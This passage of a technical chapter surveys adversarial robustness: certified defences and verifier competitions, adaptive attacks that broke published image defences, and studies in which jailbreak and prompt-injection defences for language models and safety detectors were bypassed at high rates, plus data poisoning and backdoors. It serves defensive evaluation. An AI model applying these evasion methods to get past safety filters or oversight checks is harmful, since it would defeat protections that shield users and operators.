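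Mądry and colleagues reported that their digit network also stayed quite accurate under large ℓ2 changes, up to a budget of 4.5. That result is doubtful because, as they noted, changes of this size could confuse even a person, and because they tested only with PGD, which may have missed changes that would fool the network.

Tests against a wider range of attacks found large gaps in protection. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* cites several studies in which PGD training gave little protection against other types of attack. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that adversarial training of existing ResNet-50 networks helped against changes to the structure of images but not to their colours. Talluri describes MultiRobustBench, a benchmark in which Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. When they counted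 only the most damaging attack, the models did worse than random guessing. This result depends heavily on how strong the strongest attacks are, but an average over all attacks would not have shown it.

A designer can train a model against several kinds of change to its input at once, or add new kinds as attackers invent them. Dai and colleagues tried the second approach on more than 100 combinations of attacks, and the models kept more of their resistance to earlier attacks while learning to resist new ones. The method does not guarantee resistance to a kind of change that was missing from training. The Go program KataGo was still vulnerable to new attacks after nine rounds of attack and retraining.

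## Proving that no attack exists within a bound

Robust accuracy is only an upper bound on a model's true worst-case accuracy. A certificate gives a bound from the other side. It is a mathematical proof about one input x and one budget ε:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, the model gives x′ the same label as x

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model labels correctly and for which there is a proof that no attack exists within the bound. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 network from 2020 with 32.24% certified accuracy and 32.64% robust accuracy at 8/255. Its true worst-case accuracy must lie between the two.

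A certificate covers only the stated distance and budget, and it shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. A model that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly stable, but its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%.

Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Finding the exact worst case for a ReLU network is NP-hard, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the network's size. Most methods therefore compute a pessimistic bound on the worst case, so they never certify a fragile image but may fail to certify a robust one.

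### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation replaces every number in the network with a range, described by a centre c and a radius r. A linear layer with weights W and offsets b changes them as follows:

c ← Wc + b and r ← |W|r

Here |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. At a ReLU, the method sets any negative end of the range to zero.

Suppose a small network has inputs x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, and an attacker may change each by up to 0.1. The network computes

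h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

lead = h₁ − h₂ − 0.58

The lead is the correct class's score minus the other class's score. The original input has a lead of 0.22, and an attack succeeds if it pushes the lead below zero.

| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.3 |
| h₁ | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| h₂ | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 to 0.3 |
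| Lead | 0.17 | 0.35 | −0.18 to 0.52 |

The last range includes negative numbers, so interval bounds can't certify this input, even though the true lead never falls below 0.02. The method combined the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, but no single input can produce both, because the first needs x₁ = 0.4 and the second needs x₁ = 0.6.

These errors build up with depth. If each unit in a layer sums 100 inputs with weights of ±0.1, the radius grows tenfold at every layer, while a typical signal stays about the same size. ReLUs trim some of the ranges, but in an ordinary deep network the final ranges are usually too wide to prove anything.

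### CROWN and branch and bound

CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. If a ReLU's range crosses zero, CROWN encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. In the example, h₁ is always exactly x₁ + x₂, and the upper line for h₂ gives

h₂ ≤ 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.075

Substituting this into the formula for the lead gives

lead ≥ 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.655

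The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.3, where it is −0.03. This value is much closer to the true minimum than −0.18, but it still doesn't prove that no attack exists.

A branch-and-bound verifier splits the problem at the uncertain ReLU and bounds each case separately:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and the lead is 2x₂ − 0.58, which is at least 0.02.
- If x₁ ≤ x₂, then h₂ = 0 and the lead is x₁ + x₂ − 0.58, which is at least 0.12.

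The lead is positive in both cases, so the input is certified. With k uncertain units there may be 2ᵏ cases, but a good bound can settle many of them at once. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds, includes the conditions from each split when calculating them, and processes many cases in parallel on a GPU.

### Training for a proof

Networks are much easier to certify if their designers train them for it. Adversarial training with PGD uses a loss that may be below the true worst case. Certified training uses a loss computed from bounds, which is never below the worst case:

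PGD loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss from bounds

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that training with interval bounds currently gives the best results, even though these bounds are loose. Recent methods combine interval bounds with PGD training. MTL-IBP uses a weighted average of the PGD loss and the interval loss, while SABR computes intervals for a smaller region around an image that PGD has found. After training, researchers use a stronger verifier to measure certified accuracy.

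Kaulen and colleagues tuned four such methods, using 300 trials for each method and test. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR improved on earlier results by more than one percentage point in both ordinary and certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods did about equally well, including the original interval method from 2018, so better tuning accounted for much of the apparent progress at that budget.

Kaulen and colleagues also examined the field's common practice of choosing settings on the test images. When they used separate validation images instead, the results were always worse. The proofs for individual test images are still valid, but published certified accuracies probably overstate how well these networks would do on new images.

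Checking the networks also takes a lot of computing. Verifying the selected SABR networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,585 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 227 hours without changing which networks offered the best trade-offs.

### The size of network verifiers can handle

Developers of verifiers compare their tools every year at VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Each task consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

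Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN won, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 main tasks. The table shows its results on some of these tasks.

| Task | Parameters in the network | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 5 inputs | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| CIFAR-10 vision transformers, ε = 1/255 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
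| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Tiny ImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The collision-avoidance tasks show how much verifiers have improved. The original tool took up to several days on some of them and never finished others, whereas three tools now solve them all within a 116-second limit.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 tasks let the attacker change only one pixel, so solving them does not show that a verifier can handle ordinary ℓ∞ attacks on a network of that size. The transformers are tiny, and their designers had simplified them to make verification easier, but α,β-CROWN still failed on more than a third of the transformer tasks. The designers, who also develop α,β-CROWN, had made the set of tasks harder by removing images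 that a simple method could certify.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams submitted tools that year. Eleven did in 2026, but the largest network was VGG-16 in both years. The 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 tasks. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

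A proof is only as reliable as the software that produces it. The organisers marked 94 answers from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, and one from α,β-CROWN as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks and gave ten wrong answers on other tasks. False proofs could easily go unnoticed on the transformer tasks, because their designers had removed most images with known adversarial examples.

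Rounding is another problem because many verifiers assume that a network uses exact arithmetic. Computers round at every step, so an input very close to the decision boundary may get different labels on different machines. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require verifiers to produce proofs that other software can check.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier that adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common label. It doesn't require analysing the network's internals. The certificate applies to this voting classifier, not to the original network. Researchers have also adapted voting to defend against poisoned training data.

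Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all possible noisy copies gets the winning label. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that no change smaller than this ℓ2 radius can alter the vote:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹(p) is how many standard deviations above the mean a point must be for a share p of the distribution to lie below it. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.95, the radius is 0.5 × 1.645, or about 0.82.

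Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, derive the formula by looking for the worst network that would still give the observed vote:

1. The noisy copies of the original and attacked images form two identical clouds, with their centres a distance d apart.
2. The worst network gives the winning label to the copies that are most typical of the original image compared with the attacked one. These copies all lie on one side of a flat boundary between the clouds.
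3. To contain a share p of the original's cloud, the boundary must lie σ · Φ⁻¹(p) beyond the original image.
4. The attacked image is closer to the boundary by d, so its share of winning votes is Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ ).
5. This share stays above one half as long as d is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

In the example, if an attacker moves the image by 0.6, the original label still gets at least Φ(1.645 − 1.2), or about 67%, of the vote. The vote share alone can't guarantee a larger radius, because the network might be as bad as the one in step 2. More noise increases the radius for a given vote share, but it also lowers that share by making the image harder to classify.

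The ℓ2 radius becomes much less impressive when converted to ℓ∞. An attacker who changes all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image equally can move each by only

0.82 / √3,072 ≈ 0.0148, or about 3.8/255

before leaving the certified region. The usual budget of 8/255 needs an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. Even if 99% of the votes agreed, this would take noise with σ ≈ 0.75, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1.

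For a 224×224 photograph with 150,528 colour values, certifying the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of about 6.1. Even if the network gave 99% of the noisy copies the same label, the noise would need a standard deviation σ of about 2.6, more than twice the full brightness range. Larger pictures can tolerate more noise because a network can average neighbouring pixels, but in practice this has not produced useful certificates at this budget.

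Nobody can test every possible noisy copy, so researchers estimate p from a sample and use a cautious lower limit. If 950 of 1,000 copies get the same label, p is at least about 93% with 99% confidence, and the certified radius falls from 0.82 to about 0.74. With 100,000 copies and the same share of votes, the radius is about 0.81.

The sample size also limits the certified radius. At σ = 0.5 and 99% confidence, a unanimous vote certifies a radius of 1.30 with 1,000 copies and about 1.96 with 100,000. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with 100,000 copies each takes a billion passes through the network. Predicting a label without a certificate takes fewer copies, but it still takes far more computation than the single pass an ordinary classifier needs.

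### Lipschitz-bounded networks

A third approach is to limit how fast a network's output can change. If the list of class scores never moves more than K times as far as the input in ℓ2 distance, then K is a Lipschitz bound for the network. A change of size d can shrink the gap between two scores by at most √2 · K · d, so the certified radius is

R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · K)

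With K = 1 and scores of 3 and 2, the radius is about 0.71. Computing it takes one pass through the network and involves no sampling error.

The simplest way to find K is to multiply together the maximum factor by which each layer can stretch a change. For ten layers that can each stretch a change up to 1.5 times, K is about 58 and the radius in the example drops to 0.012. Designers therefore build layers that cannot stretch changes, but this makes it harder for the network to separate similar images.

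The same principle works for ℓ∞ distance. In an ℓ∞-distance network, each unit measures the largest difference between its inputs and a stored list of numbers, so its output cannot change by more than the largest change in its inputs. In 2022, Bohang Zhang and colleagues reported 40.06% certified accuracy with such a network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

### Certified accuracy beside robust accuracy

The most recent certified results at VNN-COMP are for CNN-7, a seven-layer convolutional network, and a wider version of it. Both were trained with MTL-IBP, and the verifier α,β-CROWN checked them on 10,000 test images. "Undecided" is the share of images on which the verifier reached its 1,000-second limit.

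| Test (ℓ∞) | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At 8/255, the best uncertified network has 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. Slow verifiers explain very little of the gap, because certifying every undecided image would raise CNN-7's certified accuracy only to 36.83%. The main problem is that training a network to be provably robust makes it a much worse classifier. At 2/255, the limits of verification matter more. The wider network is more accurate on unaltered images but has lower certified accuracy, and its verifier left more than twice as many images undecided.

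Certified accuracy has also improved more slowly than uncertified accuracy. The 2020 network on RobustBench had 32.24% at 8/255, about three points less than CNN-7, while the uncertified record rose by almost eight points between 2020 and 2024. Even the ℓ∞-distance network's 40.06% is far below that record. The uncertified figure could fall if someone finds a better attack, but a sound certificate would remain valid.

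Tiny ImageNet has 64×64 pictures in 200 classes, so it is much easier than the full ImageNet. On the full dataset, the best-known certificates come from randomised smoothing. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification and reported 71% certified accuracy for ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5. Spread evenly over a 224×224 photograph, such a change moves each colour value by about a third of a brightness step. The usual ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet allows four steps, so the two results are not directly comparable.

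### Certificates for language models

Exact verifiers can handle only small parts of a language system. One set of VNN-COMP tasks uses classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, whose input is a list of 30 numbers that a language model produces from a sentence. For each original sentence, the designers generated variations with the same meaning and found the smallest box containing their lists of numbers. The verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the right label.

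Two tools solved all 1,080 of these tasks, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for the other 662. But a counterexample may be a point that no real sentence produces. The proofs also don't cover variations outside the box or the language model that produced the numbers.

Randomised smoothing can work with a full language model because it needs only the model's answers. Chen and colleagues used it on safety detectors, which are language models instructed to recognise harmful requests. Their smoothed detector makes many copies of a request, randomly masks or replaces some tokens (words or parts of words) in each, and averages the detector's scores for the copies, which run from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful. The certificate gives the number of tokens an attacker can replace without bringing the average below a chosen threshold.

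The masking version shows why the guarantees are weak. If each token is masked with probability β and the attacker has replaced d tokens, all of the replacements are hidden with probability βᵈ. Only then are the masked copies of the original and altered requests sure to look the same. If the original request scores p, the altered one is therefore certain to score at least

p − (1 − βᵈ)

With β = 0.1, even a perfect original score guarantees a score of only 0.01 after two replacements and 0.0001 after four. Chen and colleagues therefore set the threshold at 0.000046, equivalent to flagging a request if 46 out of a million altered copies look harmful. They chose this value using a set of harmless prompts but did not measure the false-alarm rate on a separate set. In six configurations they examined, raising the threshold to 0.1 reduced the average certified radius to zero.

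At the low threshold, a detector based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens on 50 short harmful requests. The certification used random replacement instead of masking, with a million samples per request. Each certificate has 99% confidence, so if the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false certificate among the 50 could be up to about 40%.

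The certificates are limited partly because changing a few words can make a harmful request harmless, and a detector should then stop flagging it. Chen and colleagues estimated that someone could change about two tokens of these requests, on average, before a further change might make them harmless. But the certificates also fell short on longer text. When the researchers repeated each request five times, their estimate of how many changed tokens a certificate could cover rose to 14.6, while the best average certificate, for a detector based on Llama-3-8B, covered only 6.84.

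Many attacks on language models add tokens to the end of a request. To cover these attacks, Chen and colleagues padded each request and certified the detector against replacements anywhere after the first ten tokens. The Llama-3-8B detector's average certified radius was 6.41 tokens with random replacement, whereas a standard attack adds 20. The certificates also cover only the detector's decision. A similar certificate for a language model's full answer is possible in principle, but Chen and colleagues expect it to be difficult in practice.

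## Testing whether a defence works

Most defences have no certificate, so the evidence for them is that attacks failed. In published tests, researchers have often concluded that a model was robust when the attack was poor. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences in *AutoAdvExBench* that later researchers showed to be ineffective.

### Detecting, cleaning and randomising inputs

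Adversarial training changes the classifier, but many other defences keep an existing classifier and add a separate component, such as a detector meant to recognise adversarial inputs so that the system can reject them. The detector may be a second network trained on normal and attacked images, or a statistical test of the image or of the classifier's activations.

An input transformation is meant to remove the attacker's change before classification. Simple versions compress the image or round its colour values to fewer levels. Purification uses a generative model trained on ordinary images. PixelDefend, for example, searches close to the input for the image with the highest probability under its model. Diffusion purification adds random noise to the image and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, in the hope that this also removes the attacker's change.

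Randomised defences resize the image by a random amount or switch off random units in the network, so the attacker can't know the exact computation in advance.

Defences often do well against attackers who ignore them. A fair test needs an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence.

### Ten detectors, 2017

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. They considered an attacker unaware of the detector, one with full access to it, and one who knew only how its designers had trained it. Even against the unaware attacker, six detectors did much worse than their designers had reported, because the original tests had used weak attacks. With full access, Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten, and on CIFAR-10 their changes to the images were imperceptible.

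One defence added an eleventh class, "adversarial", to a digit classifier and trained it on attacked images. It caught 98.5% of attacks made without knowledge of the defence. But the new classifier is also a neural network that can be attacked directly, and a direct attack succeeded every time. That attack changed images by an average ℓ2 distance of 2.26, only slightly more than the 2.05 for the undefended classifier.

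Another defence was designed to detect attacked images by their use of directions in pixel space that normal images hardly use. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the dataset of handwritten digits, whose images have a border that is almost always black. The attacks had altered that border slightly. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, they found no detectable difference.

The strongest detector ran the image through many randomised copies of the network and rejected it if their answers varied. It still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They then changed the loss so that the attack had to fool many copies at once, and it succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the changes to the image had to be about five times as large as without the detector. If they had stopped after the first attack, this defence would have looked much better than it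 was.

### Gradient masking

Many defences looked strong only because they hid useful gradients from the attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) described three ways a defence's design can hide gradients, and a way around each.

| Problem with the gradient | Typical cause | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| It is zero, missing or wrong | Rounding, compression | Substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient |
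| It changes at random | Random resizing, random units switched off | Averages it over many random versions |
| It vanishes or explodes | A long loop that rebuilds the image | Searches directly among images that the loop leaves unchanged, or approximates the loop |

The substitution is called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Suppose a defence rounds every brightness value to the nearest 0.1. A pixel at 0.34 becomes 0.3, and so does one at 0.341, so the gradient is zero and PGD makes no progress. With BPDA, the attacker uses the real defence on the forward pass but computes the gradient as if rounding changed nothing. If the classifier's loss rises with brightness, the attacker now knows to brighten the pixel. Once the pixel reaches 0.36, it rounds to 0.4 and the loss rises.

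Diffusion purification is random and takes many steps, so an attacker may have to deal with both problems at once. A test that handles only one of them could easily overstate the defence's robustness.

### Nine defences from one conference, 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly, under each paper's own threat model.

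| Defence | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations, ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |

The two defences that held up both used adversarial training. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training weakened it, since adversarial training alone kept about 50% accuracy in the same comparison. The combined model had trained against an attack that could not handle the encoding, so it was never trained on strong adversarial examples. There were signs of this in the original results, where adversarial images transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the supposedly stronger white-box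 attack left it at 80%.

The designers of random resizing had considered an attack that averages over many random choices and dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran one, and it made the classifier give every image the label they had chosen for it. The defence they partly broke was Defense-GAN, which uses a generative model to clean images of handwritten digits. Their attack on it succeeded on 45% of images.

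The study covered every eligible paper at one conference, so its failure rate is better evidence about the field at the time than the rate from a hand-picked selection would be.

### Thirteen defences, 2020

Testing then improved. Almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Still, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reduced the robustness of all thirteen defences they tested, though some robustness remained in a few cases. The designers of twelve defences confirmed the results, and those of the thirteenth did not reply. The researchers chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the results don't show how often defences fail in general.

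They needed no new techniques. One defence trained several networks to disagree with one another, and its designers had tested it with ten short PGD steps. The table shows how its accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01 fell as the attack improved.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps, as in the original test | 48% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
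| A further attack on the remaining images | 0% |

Breaking other defences required an attack with a different goal. One detector added noise to an image and checked how much the logits changed. It easily caught PGD, because PGD makes the network unusually confident, and attacks that look for the smallest change, because they stop right at the decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues chose an ordinary image from another class and altered the input until its logits matched that image's. After they also averaged over the noise, the attack always fooled the classifier and the detector caught none of the altered images.

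A defence called k-winners-take-all deliberately masked gradients by keeping only the largest activations in each layer, which made the loss jump whenever the input changed slightly. Averaging over 20,000 random changes smoothed out the jumps. This reduced the accuracy under attack of an adversarially trained network with the defence from 50.0% to 0.16%, so adding a defence had again made adversarial training less effective.

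Croce and Hein had also tried AutoAttack on four of these defences. It succeeded only partly against two that the hand-made attacks broke completely. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that for any fixed attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. They concluded that people must design adaptive attacks by hand.

### Sabre, 2024

Sabre filters noise out of an input before classification. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted the paper on it in 2024. Its designers reported that attacks on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 succeeded only 11% of the time.

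In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) found warning signs in the results published with a defence. The reported accuracy was 92.66% at ε = 0.5, a budget that lets an attacker turn every picture into the same plain grey. On a speech task, reported accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD.

Carlini then broke the published code with a tiny change. The designers revised the code three times, and each time another tiny change broke it.

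| Version | What blocked the attack | Carlini's change | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | An unnecessary BPDA step had replaced the filter's useful gradient | Removed the step | 0% |
| Second | New rounding code had a gradient that pointed the wrong way | Added BPDA | 0% |
| Third | Rounding to eight levels made the gradient zero | Skipped the rounding during the search | 0% |
| Fourth | Following the gradient made the model more accurate | Reversed the direction of the steps | 4% |

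For the second version, Carlini had to train the CIFAR-10 model because the designers had not supplied one. Using BPDA was a mistake for the first version but necessary for the second, so using a well-known attack tool does not by itself make a test adaptive.

The designers replied that they had taken "adaptive attack" to mean picking the best of several existing attacks for each input. They also said that attacks that don't use gradients were outside their threat model. Carlini correctly answered that anyone who can compute gradients can also ignore them, so a white-box attacker can run every black-box attack.

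### Twelve language-model defences, 2025

Research on language models repeated many of these mistakes. Papers often tested a defence on a fixed list of old jailbreaks or prompt injections, or with a general-purpose attack that used little computing power. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested twelve defences with attacks adapted to each.

Their automated attacks all repeat one loop: propose some texts, score how well they work, keep the best and use them to make better proposals. They did this in three ways:

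- A gradient attack estimates which word changes would help. It is unreliable, because text can't change by tiny amounts as an image can.
- A reinforcement-learning attack trains a language model to write better attacks by rewarding it for success.
- A search attack keeps a pool of candidate texts, and a language model suggests changes to them.

They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences. The table gives the automated attacks' success rates, meaning the share of test cases in which the attack achieved its goal.

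| Type of defence | Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
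| Check that the attacker is not supposed to know | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows it |

The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, also relied on a secret check, and the reinforcement-learning attack got past it in every trial. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. For example, on a standard set of fixed attacks, the rate was 2% for MetaSecAlign and as low as 1% for the first two defences in the table.

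People still did better than the programs. On a selected group of cases, the search attack succeeded in 69%, while in each case at least one competitor succeeded. Because this compares hundreds of people with one program, the result is little guide to how a typical individual attacker would do, but it shows that a failed automated search is weak evidence of safety. Nasr and colleagues also checked all the successes by hand, because a model that grades the attacks can itself be fooled.

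The rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed between them. The attackers also had plenty of computing power, so the rates show that working attacks exist but not that every attacker would find one easily. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of protection, since they block some unsophisticated attacks.

### How to judge a robustness claim

These cases suggest a procedure for reading a paper about a new defence.

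1. Find the threat model. A claim such as "90% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 against an attacker with full access" is specific enough to test. Be wary of limits on the attacker's computing time. If an attack takes ten seconds instead of one, the model is no more robust.
2. Look for an attack that someone designed for this defence after finishing it. The attack should cover every part of the system, including any detector, and the paper should explain what the researchers tried. AutoAttack is a useful minimum but does not replace this step.
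3. Compare the defence with a simpler one. If it includes adversarial training, the paper should also test adversarial training alone. One of the thirteen defences from 2020 fell from 57% to 43.9%, and the same network without it had 42.5%.
4. For a detector, ask for the false-alarm rate. A version of the "adversarial class" detector caught 70% of attacks on CIFAR-10 but also rejected 40% of normal images.
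5. Check the results for the warning signs below.
6. Look for the code and the trained model. Seven of the ten detectors from 2017 had no public code, and Carlini could find Sabre's bugs only by reading its code.

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| More steps do not help, or one step works better than many | The longer attack has probably got stuck |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | The gradients are probably misleading |
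| A very large budget fails to bring accuracy to zero | A working attack would fool the model on every image |
| Random changes fool the model where gradient attacks fail | The gradient attack is missing nearby adversarial examples |
| Accuracy stays level as the budget grows | A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows |

Any one of these signs is a reason to ask for a better attack, but it doesn't prove that the defence is weak. The absence of signs is also little evidence that the defence works. The paper on the noise-based detector had no clear warning signs, partly because it reported so few numbers.

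The last thing to check is the arithmetic. Suppose a model classifies 930 of 1,000 test images correctly. Attack A fools it on 150 of these, and attack B fools it on 60 that A missed:

930 − 150 − 60 = 720 correct, so robust accuracy is 72.0%

An image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it, because a real attacker can use whichever attack works. For example, a model might classify 930 of 1,000 test images correctly when there is no attack. If attack A fools it on 150 of those images and attack B on 140, with 80 images in common, its robust accuracy is 78.0% against A alone and 79.0% against B alone. At least one attack succeeds on 210 images, so its robust accuracy against both is 72.0%. A paper that reports the lower of the two separate figures overstates robust accuracy by six percentage points.

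A paper can also report the same result as an attack success rate of 22.6%, because the two attacks fooled the model on 210 of the 930 images it had classified correctly. With 1,000 images, the sampling error on the 72.0% robust accuracy is about ±2.8 points at 95% confidence, so a one-point lead over another paper's defence may be due to chance.

### AI agents as testers

Designing an attack for each defence takes an expert's time. To test whether AI agents could do it, Carlini and colleagues assembled 75 implementations of image defences in March 2025. Of these, 51 came from research code and 24 had been rewritten for a self-study course to make them easy to analyse. An agent succeeded if it cut a model's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

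Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the defences in research code according to the paper's text, or 17% according to a figure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the research defences (11 of 51).

Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences to run in the required form and obtained gradients for 22. A single-step attack worked on 13 and a multi-step attack on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow library. The agents also lacked skill at attacking, and when a defence masked its gradients, they never found the right fix.

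These rates describe models from 2024 and early 2025. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so the rates are a poor guide to what current agents can do. By October 2025, language models were already writing many of the attacks in Nasr and colleagues' tests, although people still chose the method for each defence. An agent that writes a new attack for every defence avoids the main weakness of a fixed test such as AutoAttack. But a defence may still be weak even if the agent fails to break it.

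*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes a "persistent cycle" of new defences and adaptive attacks that break them. It concludes that no defence yet combines practical robustness with proof and the ability to scale.

### Whether attacks face a softer standard

Some researchers think this record partly reflects unfair standards. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that an attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to work across many models, datasets and new attacks without much loss of accuracy or speed. Zhang's examples include attacks that reconstruct private training data from the gradients people share when they train a model together. These attacks often work best when each gradient comes from a single record, which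 is rare in practice. Zhang suggests that such standards help explain why attack papers outnumber defence papers.

The usual reply is that attack and defence papers make different claims. As Athalye and colleagues put it, one working attack shows that someone can bypass a defence, but a defender must show that no attack can succeed. Zhang accepts this difference. Another reply is that researchers must understand the threats before they can defend against them. Zhang finds this less convincing for adversarial examples, which researchers have studied for years, and thinks another attack there may be worth less than a better defence.

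The first reply justifies demanding strong evidence for defences, but attacks need realistic tests too. The claim that stickers endanger commercial cars is also broad, and the published traffic-sign attacks described earlier mostly failed on real cars. Defenders can also make narrower claims. A filter that blocks most known prompt injections with few false alarms may be worth using, as long as its designers do not claim that it stops an attacker who knows about it.

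## Poisoning training data and protecting it

The attacks described so far target a finished model. Poisoning attacks change the training data instead, so the model is already faulty when its owner starts testing it. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, 2022) reviewed more than 100 papers on poisoning attacks and defences from the previous 15 years. Poisoning attacks have three main goals.

| Goal | What the attacker changes | Accuracy on clean test data |
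|---|---|---|
| Lower accuracy overall | Training examples or their labels | Falls |
| Cause one chosen error | Training examples | Almost unchanged |
| Plant a backdoor | Training examples, and later the inputs that carry the trigger | Almost unchanged |

An attacker who poisons training data to cause one specific error must choose the target before training, whereas a backdoor works on any suitable input to which the attacker can add the trigger.

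### Lowering accuracy overall

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 points at 0 and an attacker adds ten at 100. The mean moves to 1,000/1,010, or about 0.99, while the median stays at 0. If the attacker puts the ten points at 10,000 instead, the mean rises to about 99 and the median is still 0. To shift the median, the attacker would need to add about as many points as there are original points.

Ordinary training behaves more like the mean because each step follows the average gradient over a batch of examples, so a few extreme examples can have a large influence.

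The simplest attack is label flipping, such as marking spam as legitimate mail. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes work by Xiao and Eckert, who searched for the flips that would most increase a classifier's error.

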